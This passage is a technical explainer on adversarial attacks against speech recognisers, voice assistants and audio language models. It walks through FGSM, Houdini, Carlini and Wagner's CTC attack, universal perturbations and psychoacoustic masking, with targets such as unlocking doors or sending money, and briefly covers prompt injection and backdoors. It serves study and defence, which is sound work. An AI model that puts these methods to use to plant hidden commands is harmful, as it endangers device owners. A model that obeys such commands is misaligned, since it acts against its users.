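# Adversarial attacks on dialogue and voice-assistant systems, compared with attacks on image classifiers

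## How voice assistants turn sound into action, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial attack on a voice assistant or chatbot uses specially crafted input to try to make the system do what the attacker wants without the user noticing anything wrong. The input may be a song with faint noise mixed in, or an ordinary-looking web page that a chatbot reads for a user. Researchers first studied such attacks in depth on image classifiers, programs that label pictures with terms such as "cat" or "stop sign", and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

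A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa or Apple's Siri, listens for spoken requests, interprets them and acts on them. A dialogue system is any program that converses with people in text or speech, so the term covers both voice assistants and typed chatbots. The danger with assistants comes mostly from their ability to act on requests. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who takes over a home device and opens the garage door without the owner's knowledge.

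### One request, step by step

The owner says the wake word and then "open the garage door". The device has been processing sound all along, but only to detect the wake word. Apple's account of the system it built for iOS 17 describes several stages. A small neural network on a low-power processor scores each moment of sound against 23 states: three for each of the seven phonemes (units of speech sound) in the trigger phrases, one for silence and one for background. The device discards audio that does not contain the trigger. If the score is high enough, a larger network checks the same audio again, and on personal devices such as phones another component compares the voice with a stored profile of the owner. Further models examine the whole request, because a word like "seriously" can trigger a device that is waiting for "Siri".

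The sound weakens with distance, bounces off walls and mixes with everything else audible in the room before it reaches the microphone. The microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals, 16,000 times a second on an iPhone, according to Apple. A two-second request therefore becomes a list of 32,000 numbers, called samples. This rate captures frequencies up to 8,000 hertz (cycles per second), which is enough for most of what distinguishes one speech sound from another.

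Software then finds the stretches that contain speech, filters out noise and high frequencies, and cuts the result into short overlapping frames. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), gives the usual frame length as 20 milliseconds, short enough that the sound of a voice hardly changes within it. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, uses 25-millisecond frames and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds, so two seconds of speech yield about 200 frames (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

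For each frame, a Fourier transform works out how much energy the sound has at each frequency. The software pools these energies into bands that follow the mel scale, which spaces pitches roughly as listeners perceive them:

mel(f) = 1127 · ln(1 + f/700)

By this formula, the range from 0 to 1,000 hertz spans 1,000 mels, while the range from 4,000 to 8,000 hertz spans only about 694. The recogniser therefore gets finer detail at low frequencies, where vowels differ, than at high ones. A logarithm then compresses the energy values, again imitating the ear. The resulting numbers, 128 per frame in Whisper's case, are called features. Computing them loses information, so many different sounds produce the same or nearly the same features.

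A neural network uses the features to compute a probability for each character in every frame. The software then has to turn these probabilities into a sentence. In one common method, connectionist temporal classification, it assigns a character or a special blank symbol to each frame, merges consecutive repeats and then deletes the blanks. A blank between two identical letters keeps them from merging. If underscores stand for blanks, "ddoo_orr" becomes "door", but without the blank it would become "dor".

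Many such sequences lead to the same word, so picking the likeliest character in every frame can give the wrong answer. Suppose one sequence that collapses to "dor" has a probability of 0.4, and two sequences that collapse to "door" have 0.3 each. The best single sequence spells "dor", but "door" is the more probable word, at 0.6 in total. Adding up every possible sequence would take far too long, so recognisers approximate the sum with a beam search, which carries a limited number of promising candidates forward from frame to frame. They usually also consult a language model, which estimates how likely a string of words is in the first place:

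score = log P(sentence | sound) + λ · log P(sentence)

The weight λ sets how much the language model influences the transcript. The language model helps the system choose "garage door" over "garage dour", even where the sound fits both. Whisper instead generates the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the recording and on the text so far, so the network learns its own language model.

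Finally, a conventional assistant interprets the sentence by parsing it to find the action and its object, matching them to a command, and sending that command to the garage door's controller. In the simplest designs, these later stages receive only the transcript, so any sound transcribed as "open the garage door" opens the door.

### Audio language models

Newer systems can replace the middle of this chain with an audio language model, which takes sound directly as input and needs no separate transcription step. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design. A speech encoder turns the waveform into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and an adapter shortens the series and converts it to the form in which the language model represents text. The language model then generates its output from both the speech vectors and any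 written instructions. For the garage door, it could go from the sound to the command without producing a transcript.

Designers have practical reasons for this. A chain of separate models adds delay, and a transcript drops the tone of voice, which makes sarcasm hard to detect. Errors can also compound from one component to the next. *GSLM2* (2026) includes a small test of this, comparing a text model working from Whisper's transcripts with a model trained directly on speech. On one group of tasks, the text model did about as well with the transcripts (80.5%) as with the correct text (80.1%). On two other groups, it did substantially worse with the transcripts, and the speech model beat it. Those models had only 300 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about commercial products. Arora and colleagues still regard the conventional chain as a strong baseline for many tasks.

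Merging the stages also lets spoken input serve as either an instruction or context, meaning material for the model to work on. When a user asks for a summary of a recorded meeting, the voices in the recording enter the model in the same form as the user's request.

### The image classifier and the panda

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model makes a mistake but a person notices nothing wrong. The alteration is called a perturbation. Both terms come from work on image classifiers, which are simpler than the voice-assistant chain above. An image classifier takes in pixel values, computes a score for every possible label, and outputs the label with the highest score.

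The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by the Google researchers Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. A network called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern of noise, which the network had labelled "nematode" with 8.2% confidence when given the noise alone. The result still looked like the same panda, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

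They made the noise by turning the usual training method around. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to lower a cost that measures how wrong its answers are. The gradient gives the direction in which each adjustment should go. The attack leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient for the pixels instead, to find out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the cost. It then moves every value by the same small amount, ε, in the harmful direction:

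x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, θ is the network's parameters and J is the loss function. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry in the gradient. The method is called the "fast gradient sign method" because a single backward pass through the network computes the gradient. No pixel value changes by more than ε.

For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* explains that the researchers changed the more precise 32-bit numbers that the network takes as input, and that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit picture. Saving the altered panda as a normal image file would presumably have restored the original. The experiment showed a weakness in the network, but not that the attack could still work after the image was printed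 and photographed.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such small changes to the number of inputs. Suppose a single unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε · m · n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so with weights of size 0.01 and ε at 0.007, the sum rises by about 10.5. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift it by only about 0.03, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel.

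The researchers argued that modern deep networks, though not single sums, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and they offered as evidence the success of their method, which needs little computation. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This result fits their explanation but does not rule out others. The altered digits also stretch the definition of an adversarial example, because the researchers used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a visible change, although people can still read the digits easily. Researchers often call such inputs adversarial examples too, so it is worth checking whether a person would miss the change entirely or would notice it without being misled.

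### What the attacker wants and knows

The panda attack was untargeted: it forced a wrong label, and nobody had asked for "gibbon" in particular. A targeted attack forces an output the attacker chose. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the one-step formula for that case too:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t))

The chosen label t replaces the correct one, and the minus sign means that the step lowers the loss for t. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the inventors of this one-step method designed it for speed, not to find the smallest change that works. A later refinement takes many smaller steps, keeps the change within the same limit, and gets better results.

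An untargeted attack on the command "open the garage door" changes the transcript, so the door stays shut, which is a nuisance for the owner. A targeted attack is more serious because it makes the assistant transcribe a song on the radio as "open the garage door". This kind of attack requires a loss function that scores whole sentences instead of single labels.

Both formulas contain θ, so the attacker needs the model's parameters. An attack with that knowledge is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. The attacker can still estimate gradients by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes. Chen and colleagues also use the term grey box for partial knowledge, such as knowing how a recogniser computes its features but not what its network contains.

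### Decibels, signal-to-noise ratio and word error rate

Decibels express the ratio of two powers as ten times its base-10 logarithm, so doubling the power of a sound adds about 3 decibels and multiplying it by 100 adds 20. The noise level of a room in decibels is measured relative to a fixed reference near the quietest sound people can hear.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of an attack applies the same formula to the power of the original recording and the power of the perturbation. Suppose a song has an average amplitude of 0.1 and the perturbation one of 0.001. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the ratio of powers is 10,000 and the SNR is 40 decibels. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation, but not necessarily a less noticeable one, because, as Chen and colleagues caution, the SNR reflects the size of the change and not how people perceive it. The same hiss can be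 inaudible during a drum roll and obvious in the pause that follows. Asking listeners is the direct way to find out whether they notice a perturbation.

Word error rate (WER) measures how far a transcript is from a reference text. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference. If "open the garage door" is transcribed as "open a garage", one of the four words is wrong and one is missing, so the WER is 50%. Extra words can push the rate past 100%. If the same command is transcribed as "oh pen the car itch adore", there are three wrong words and two extra ones, so the WER is 125%.

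An untargeted attacker wants a high word error rate (WER) against what the speaker said, while a targeted attacker wants a WER of zero against the chosen phrase. WER gives every word equal weight, a weakness that Jurafsky and Martin acknowledge. If the speaker says "open the garage door," the transcripts "um, open the garage door" and "don't open the garage door" both have a WER of 25%, but only the second changes what the assistant should do.

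Recognisers also make many mistakes when no one is attacking them. Jurafsky and Martin list typical error rates from around 2023 and 2024 of 1.4% for clearly recorded audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. An assistant on a kitchen shelf works in conditions closer to the dinner party, although people tend to speak more slowly and clearly to a machine than to each other.

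### Where an attack can enter

The table lists the stages a request passes through between the room and the garage. Chen and colleagues describe ways to attack every stage up to the interpretation of language. The last row applies to assistants that use a language model to read documents and operate other software.

| Stage | What an attacker can exploit |
|---|---|
| Air | The microphone records a mixture, so a hidden loudspeaker can add sound to the owner's voice. |
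| Microphone | Ultrasound, laser light or electromagnetic waves can make the sensor produce a signal that corresponds to no audible speech. |
| Features | Different sounds share the same features, so a command can sound like meaningless noise to people. |
| Model | A perturbation can shift the network's probabilities towards another transcript. |
| Language | Words that sound alike, or phrases with similar meanings, can trigger the wrong operation. |
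| Tools | Instructions hidden in a document or recording can lead the assistant to misuse its access (prompt injection). |

An attack on the speech-recognition model closely resembles the panda example from image classification. An ultrasonic command differs because it exploits a fault in the hardware, and the recogniser may transcribe the microphone's signal correctly. Some researchers feed an altered audio file directly into the software, bypassing the air and the microphone. Others play the file from a loudspeaker, so the perturbation must still work after the sound has travelled through the room.

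### Cloned voices, replayed recordings and poisoned data

Three other threats often come up in the same discussions, and two of them concern identity. Apple distinguishes speaker recognition, which establishes who is speaking, from speech recognition, which establishes what was said. A cloned voice, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, attacks speaker recognition. The system transcribes the words correctly but wrongly accepts the speaker as the owner. A replay attack uses the owner's real voice. Someone records the owner saying "open the garage door" and plays it back later, and anyone nearby can hear what the command is.

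Adversarial examples can also target speaker recognition. Abdullah and colleagues mention an attacker who perturbs a recording so that the system identifies the wrong speaker. Such an attack differs from voice cloning because a person and the system identify different speakers from the same sound, while a good clone may fool both.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, whereas an adversarial example works on a finished model and leaves it unchanged. A backdoor is harder to classify. The attacker plants training recordings so that the finished recogniser will respond to, say, a faint click, and later plays the click. The result looks just like an adversarial example, because a small sound that nobody notices produces the wrong transcript. But the click has no effect on a recogniser trained on clean data, while the noise added to the panda image worked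 without any tampering.

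## Making a recogniser output a chosen sentence

In a targeted attack on an image classifier, the attacker picks one label from a fixed list, but a speech recogniser has no such list. Mozilla's open-source recogniser DeepSpeech spells its output with 26 letters and a space, so there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings as long as "open the garage door", too many for any network to compute a separate score for each.

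Timing adds another difficulty. An image label applies to the whole picture, but each letter of a sentence has to fall at some point in the recording, and the attacker does not know in advance where. DeepSpeech computes a set of character probabilities for each frame, at 50 frames a second. In a two-second recording, more than 10³¹ different sequences of characters and blanks collapse to "open the garage door".

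A decoding step also turns the network's probabilities into the transcript. A small change in those probabilities usually leaves the transcript the same, but the text changes abruptly when another candidate scores higher than the leading one. An attacker who looks only at the transcript therefore has no gradient to follow.

### Houdini and similar-sounding phrases

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, tackled this last problem. They wanted to attack the word error rate (WER) directly, but it is a count of mistakes and has no useful gradient. Their solution was to multiply it by a factor that changes smoothly:

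Houdini loss = P(g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ) · WER(ŷ, y)

Here ŷ is the current transcript of the sound x, and g is the network's score for a sentence. In a targeted attack, y is the sentence the attacker wants. The first factor is the probability that the target's score minus the current transcript's score is less than γ, a random number drawn from a normal distribution. This probability falls smoothly as the target's score rises, so the attacker can compute a gradient.

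The method worked well for untargeted attacks on a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech. With the smallest perturbation tested, it produced 2.3 times the word error rate of the same attack using the recogniser's ordinary training loss. Targeted attacks got close to the chosen sentence without matching it, and only when it sounded like the original. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", the researchers chose the target "a green thank saint frenzier", and the recogniser output "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". In a second example, the target was "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness", and only the words "am right" came out correctly.

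Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on vision. The same method had produced chosen outputs from an image segmentation system, which labels every pixel in a picture. One output was the outline of a cartoon character that was not in the picture. Labels for thousands of pixels can be combined in far more ways than the letters of a short sentence, so the number of possible outputs cannot have been the main obstacle with speech. One difference is that each pixel's label has a fixed place, unlike the letters of a sentence.

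### A loss that covers every possible timing

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the method DeepSpeech uses to turn frames into text, comes with a loss that deals with the unknown timing. An alignment is a sequence with one symbol per frame that collapses to the desired phrase. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. The probability of the phrase is the sum over all its alignments, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

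CTC loss = −log Σ (probability of each alignment of the target)

Suppose a recording has only three frames and the network gives these probabilities:

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Five alignments collapse to "no": "nno", "noo", "_no", "n_o" and "no_". Their probabilities are 0.108, 0.144, 0.054, 0.108 and 0.072, which add up to 0.486, so the loss for "no" is 0.72. For an attacker who wants the recogniser to output "on", the alignments are "oon", "onn", "_on", "o_n" and "on_". Their probabilities add up to 0.031, so the loss is 3.47.

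All these numbers change smoothly with the network's output, which changes smoothly with the sound, so the attacker can compute how to adjust each sound sample to raise the 0.031. The attacker does not need to choose the timing, because the alignments that already fit the sound best have the most influence on the gradient. For a real recording, an algorithm computes the total quickly by reusing the partial sums that many alignments share.

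### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this loss to make DeepSpeech output any sentence they chose. Their attack was white-box, and they fed the altered files directly into the software. They counted an attempt as a success only if the transcript matched the target exactly.

They started from a simple statement of the problem. Given a recording x and a target sentence t, find the perturbation δ that solves:

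minimise dBₓ(δ) such that C(x + δ) = t

C(x + δ) is the transcript of the altered recording. The measure dBₓ(δ) compares the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording. A lower number means a quieter perturbation, unlike with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which does not compare peaks. At −31 decibels, for example, the perturbation's peak is about 2.8% of the recording's.

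The condition C(x + δ) = t is either true or false, so gradient methods work poorly on it. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty, the CTC loss multiplied by a weight c. If this loss reaches zero, the transcript must be t. But the transcript can also be t while the loss is well above zero, so the attack may make the perturbation louder than necessary.

The peak measure caused trouble too, because the search tended to oscillate around a solution without settling. A penalty on the peak acts only on the loudest sample, and once that sample shrinks, another becomes the loudest. They therefore penalised the energy of the whole perturbation and turned the peak into a fixed limit, τ:

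minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t) such that dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The limit τ starts high, which makes a solution easy to find. Each time the search finds one, the attacker lowers τ and continues from there, until the search fails. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps. At each step, they computed the gradient from the loss back through the network and the feature calculation to the individual sound samples.

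This attack probably succeeded because of its long search, which first finds a loud perturbation that produces the target sentence and then makes the perturbation quieter. The CTC loss alone does not explain the success, because Houdini's sentence scores also summed over all alignments.

### A second loss for quieter perturbations

The CTC loss wastes some of the perturbation. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the transcript already reads "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but reducing the CTC loss also makes the network more certain of the "A". Carlini and Wagner's second loss compares the target character in each frame with its strongest rival:

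ℓ = max(highest rival score − target score, 0)

Once the target character is ahead, the loss for that frame is zero, and the attack stops pushing. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, but its explanation fits the version given here.)

This loss can only be computed if the attacker knows which character belongs in each frame, so the attack has two stages. The first uses the CTC loss to find a working adversarial example, from which the attacker reads the most likely symbol in each frame. The second keeps this alignment fixed and uses the new loss to find a quieter perturbation. Each frame also gets its own weight, because a single weight large enough for the character that is hardest to produce would be too large for the rest.

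### What the attack achieved

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated speech, and chose ten wrong sentences at random for each. The attack succeeded for every pair. They then tried several harder or easier variations:

| Task | Mean distortion | Perturbation's peak relative to the original's |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
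| The same, second loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech to 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Classical music to a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The −31 decibel figure is an average of values from about −15 to −45. Carlini and Wagner compare it to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking, but this comparison does not show whether listeners would notice the perturbation.

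The improvement to −38 decibels holds only for greedy decoding, which picks the most likely symbol in every frame. A beam search can still rank another sentence above the one with the most likely single alignment, as it ranked "door" above "dor". Its transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original sentence but did not match the target exactly.

DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame, or 50 characters a second. The 20 characters of "open the garage door", plus a blank to separate the two o's, would fit into 0.42 seconds. A short clip can therefore carry a much longer command than anyone could speak in that time.

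Turning speech into silence took the least distortion, which helps explain why longer recordings were easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, and the attacker can suppress the unwanted ones and keep those that happen to suit the target. With a short recording, the attacker has to create characters from scratch. Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 decibels of distortion. Silencing also works on newer systems. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes short sounds that stop language models with speech input from responding, with a success rate above 95%.

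Carlini and Wagner's perturbations stopped working when played through a loudspeaker, and even faint random noise added to the file could undo them. Making them withstand such noise took about 10 decibels more distortion, and making them survive MP3 compression took about 15.

### Why one gradient step was not enough

The panda attack used a single gradient step. Carlini and Wagner tried the same on speech, moving every sound sample by an equal amount in the direction that should reduce the loss for the target sentence. They compared this with moving in a straight line towards an adversarial example they had already found. Close to the original recording, the single-step direction reduced the loss faster, but the loss soon levelled off. The loss along the straight line kept falling until the transcript matched the target.

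The gradient describes how the loss changes close to the starting point. If a network is almost linear, moving in the same direction keeps lowering the loss over a longer distance. Carlini and Wagner attribute the single-step attack's failure on speech to the feature calculation and to DeepSpeech's recurrent network, which applies another non-linear operation each time it carries information from one frame to the next. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each small step, so it can change direction as the loss curves.

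Part of this contrast may come from the attacks' different goals rather than from a difference between speech and images. The panda attack was untargeted, and Carlini and Wagner found that one step was also enough to cause untargeted errors in speech.

G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025) made the same division in *Decoding Deception*, using single-step attacks only to cause arbitrary errors and 350-step attacks to produce chosen sentences. On wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that takes the raw waveform, one step raised the WER from 3.3% to 15.4% at an SNR of 32 decibels, and to 45.4% at about 22 decibels. Each example took less than ten seconds to make.

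Even untargeted attacks, though, benefit greatly from more steps. On the smallest version of Whisper, the single-step attack by G and colleagues raised the WER only from 5.60% to 5.66% at an SNR of 35 decibels. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, used 200 steps at the same SNR and raised it to around 100%. The gap is very large, although the two results are not strictly comparable because G and colleagues perturbed Whisper's input features and Olivier and Raj perturbed the sound itself.

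### Do the differences between speech and images protect recognisers?

Abdullah and colleagues argued in 2020 that results on images do not simply carry over to speech, because the structure of a speech recogniser changes which attacks are available and makes optimisation harder. They knew of Carlini and Wagner's success, so they were not claiming that attacks on speech are impossible.

Abdullah and colleagues first noted that image classifiers almost always work directly on pixels, whereas recognisers often use features that engineers designed by hand. This difference did not protect DeepSpeech, because every operation in the feature calculation has a usable gradient. Learning the features from data does not seem to help either. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on three versions of wav2vec 2.0,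 which has no hand-designed features. It succeeded every time, at SNRs of 32 to 35 decibels. As Abdullah and colleagues also pointed out, hand-designed features mainly give attackers an additional target, because different sounds can produce the same features.

Next, speech is sequential. In a recurrent network, each step depends on the ones before it, so an attacker has to trace the gradient back through all of them. Over many steps the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Carlini and Wagner's perfect success rate on a recurrent network shows that an attacker can overcome this, but the comparison by Olivier and Raj suggests that the difficulty is real:

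| Recogniser | Success rate | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, separate decoder | 66% | 14 dB |
| Recurrent, CTC | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer, separate decoder | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, CTC | 100% | 40 dB |

Olivier and Raj attacked 100 recordings on each model and picked whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the original. The recurrent networks resisted better, and the attacks that did succeed on them used much louder perturbations. But most newer recognisers use transformers, which process all the frames together instead of passing a state from one to the next. The move to transformers made recognisers more accurate but, at least with this attack, easier for an attacker to control. The transformers resisted better in untargeted attacks with a simpler method. Olivier and Raj could not explain this, so the result may depend as much on the attack algorithms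 as on the networks.

The third part of the argument is that the output is discrete. Text consists of separate characters or words, and a step such as beam search has no gradient. Abdullah and colleagues reasoned that the attacker must find a substitute that has one or spend much more effort, and may not always reach the target. The CTC loss is such a substitute, but it did not remove the problem completely, since Carlini and Wagner's quietest perturbations failed against a beam search.

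Whisper produces tokens one by one instead of using CTC, so the attacker can add up a loss for each target token without summing over alignments. When Olivier and Raj tried the Carlini–Wagner attack on Whisper, it worked poorly at first because the first token was especially hard to change. After they doubled that token's weight in the loss, the attack produced the exact target for 53% to 100% of recordings, depending on the model, even though Whisper used beam search.

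This somewhat supports the warning that optimisation does not guarantee success, but the evidence is thin. Olivier and Raj used only 17 recordings and one target sentence. They also say they counted only attacks with an SNR above 30 decibels, yet they report an average of 26.6 decibels for the largest model, so the 82% success rate against it is hard to interpret.

Generating text token by token can even help the attacker. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) trained a sound of about one second to go before any speech. In models that generate text this way, the opening sound strongly influences the first tokens, which influence the ones that follow. After the target sentence, the model produces an end-of-transcript token, so the user's words never appear. On eight such models, the transcript matched the target exactly in 84% to nearly 100% of cases. A CTC recogniser predicts the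 characters in each frame separately, so a short sound has a more local effect. Liu and colleagues could add a phrase to the beginning of a CTC transcript, but report no results for replacing the whole transcript.

Audio language models are a further test of the argument because they produce free text, not just transcripts. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked one such model, Qwen2-Audio, in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They started without a recording and optimised two or four seconds of noise, using the gradient from the target text back to the sound. The three targets were "Hey Qwen", a request to delete calendar events and a request to send money. The model produced the exact text in all ten random trials of every setting. Its discrete output did not prevent the attack, although the model only wrote the words and had no calendar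 or bank account to act on.

Abdullah and colleagues also said that researchers knew little about how to attack components that are not neural networks, such as the hidden Markov models in older recognisers. However, their survey lists successful targeted attacks on Kaldi, a recogniser with such a component. Recent recognisers often consist of a single neural network.

The structural differences may matter more for transfer, which is when an adversarial example made on one model also works against another. A follow-up paper, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah et al., 2022), identified six factors that affect the transfer of targeted attacks, including hand-designed features, recurrent networks and the type of output. An attacker with full knowledge of a model can compute gradients that take all of these factors into account,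 but one who has to guess at them cannot.

### Cost and loudness since 2018

Targeted attacks now take fewer steps than they did in 2018, but the perturbations have not become consistently quieter:

| Attack | Recogniser | Gradient steps | Time per example | Loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | DeepSpeech | up to 5,000 | about 1 hour | −31 dB (peak) |
| Olivier and Raj, 2022 | Whisper medium | 2,000 | about 25 minutes | SNR 29.5 dB (multilingual), 40.5 dB (English-only) |
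| G and colleagues, 2025 | Distil-Whisper large-v3 | 350 | 5–10 minutes | SNR 15–32 dB |

The progress is smaller than the times suggest. Carlini and Wagner used a consumer graphics card, while Olivier and Raj used an A100, a much faster data-centre processor. Carlini and Wagner had also already cut the time to a few minutes per example, plus some individual fine-tuning, by working on ten examples at once.

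The attack by G and colleagues needs less computation than the one by Olivier and Raj, but its perturbation is often louder. G and colleagues' published examples suggest that this happens when the target phrase sounds unlike the original. Changing "call 911" to "call 999" left an SNR of 31 decibels, and changing "Hey Alexa" to "Hey Roger" left 30. Turning a line from a novel, "A cold, lucid indifference reigned in his soul", into a command to cancel the user's schedule left only 15. This pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only five targeted examples and no overall success rate. Houdini had produced only similar-sounding phrases, but attackers can now produce unrelated ones too.

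Universal perturbations save the attacker more effort, because each is optimised once and then works on many different inputs. The sound made by Liu and colleagues is one example. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) presents a more efficient way to make them, which computes gradients only for the part of an audio language model that processes sound and skips the seven-billion-parameter language model. Each step was 3.7 times as fast and needed roughly half the memory. For three target phrases, including "Unlock the door", average success rates ranged from 73% to 93% on recordings not used in the optimisation.

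Attacks designed to work when played through a loudspeaker can take hours to compute. The most successful version in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) took 11.5 hours, and listeners still heard the perturbation as noise.

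## Perturbations that listeners do not notice

Protopopov's listeners heard the perturbation as noise, but an attack can succeed even if people hear it. Someone who hears a crackle under a song on the radio will probably blame the reception. Researchers use "imperceptible" and similar words for four different properties:

| Property | What the owner of the device hears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | The altered recording sounds the same as the original. | A song with a command hidden beneath the melody |
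| Inconspicuous | There is some noise, but it seems harmless. | A song with a slight hiss |
| Unintelligible | There is an odd sound without recognisable words. | Garbled noise that a recogniser transcribes as a command |
| Outside human hearing | Nothing | A command carried by ultrasound |

An indistinguishable or inconspicuous perturbation is a change to an existing recording, much like the noise added to the panda image, whereas attacks with garbled noise or ultrasound don't require an existing recording. To test whether a change is indistinguishable, researchers must have people compare the altered recording with the original. The owner of a voice assistant has no original to compare, so an attacker usually needs only an inconspicuous change. Even an indistinguishable change can attract attention if the recording itself is out of place, such as birdsong coming from a kitchen speaker.

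### Why a limit borrowed from images lets a hiss through

Carlini and Wagner measured the peak of the perturbation because image researchers usually limit the largest change to any pixel, a measure known as the L∞ norm. A common limit for images is 8 steps on a scale of 255, or 3.1% of the range. Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 decibels looks similar. If the loudest sample of a recording has a value of 10,000, the perturbation's peak is:

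10,000 × 10^(−31/20) ≈ 282

A change of 282 is 2.8% of the recording's peak, but this percentage is not directly comparable with the image limit. The image limit is a fraction of the whole pixel scale, regardless of what the picture shows, whereas the audio figure is relative to the loudest moment of one recording. Samples in 16-bit audio can go up to 32,767, so 282 is only 0.9% of the maximum. Applying the image limit to audio on a scale from −1 to 1 would allow changes of about 1,028, or 10% of this recording's peak. On the same scale, the audio perturbation is much smaller than the image perturbation, yet people can often hear it.

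One reason is that people can hear sounds across a huge range of levels. Even a perturbation as faint as the background noise of a quiet room is audible when no other sound masks it. Speech has many pauses, and a uniform limit lets the perturbation continue at the same strength through all of them. If the background noise in a pause peaks at an amplitude of 100, a perturbation of 282 is 9 decibels louder. The nearest equivalent in a photograph is a smooth area such as a clear sky, where added noise is easiest to see.

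The ear also separates sound by frequency. Most of a voice's energy is at low frequencies, so it does little to mask a high-frequency perturbation, which people hear as a hiss. The eye, by contrast, tends to blur fine-grained noise in an image, because at a normal viewing distance neighbouring pixels run together and their changes partly cancel.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, measured how strong perturbations are in the pauses around speech. They attacked a network that recognises single spoken commands, using universal perturbations with an average peak below −40 decibels for every class except silence. Earlier papers had treated anything below −32 decibels as acceptable. They then separated the part of each recording containing 95% of its energy, which is mostly the voice, from the background before and after it, and compared average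 amplitudes instead of peaks. In about half the recordings, the perturbation in the background was above −20 decibels, which means its amplitude was more than a tenth of the original sound's there.

### Auditory masking

In auditory masking, a louder sound makes a quieter one inaudible when the two are close in pitch or time. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Neural Network-Based Voice Processing Systems* (2021) distinguishes two forms. In frequency masking, the sounds occur together, and the louder one raises the level the quieter one must reach to be heard, most strongly at nearby frequencies. In temporal masking, the quieter sound comes just before or just after the louder one. Lea Schönherr, who studies these attacks, told Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2019) that while the ear is processing a sound at a particular frequency, people cannot hear quiet sounds for a few milliseconds.

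MP3 compression relies on the same effect. The encoder estimates a masking threshold, the level below which listeners will miss a sound, and saves space by discarding detail that falls under it. An attacker can use the threshold to decide where to put a perturbation, setting a separate loudness limit for each frequency at each moment instead of one limit for the whole recording. Suppose that during a loud vowel the threshold is 45 decibels at 500 hertz and 10 decibels at 6,000 hertz. A perturbation of 30 decibels would be inaudible at 500 hertz and audible at 6,000 hertz. When the vowel stops, the threshold at 500 hertz falls, and the perturbation there has to become quieter.

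Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, built such an attack on the recogniser Kaldi, using the thresholds from MP3 compression. For each frequency and moment, they calculated how much room was left for the perturbation:

Φ = H − D + λ

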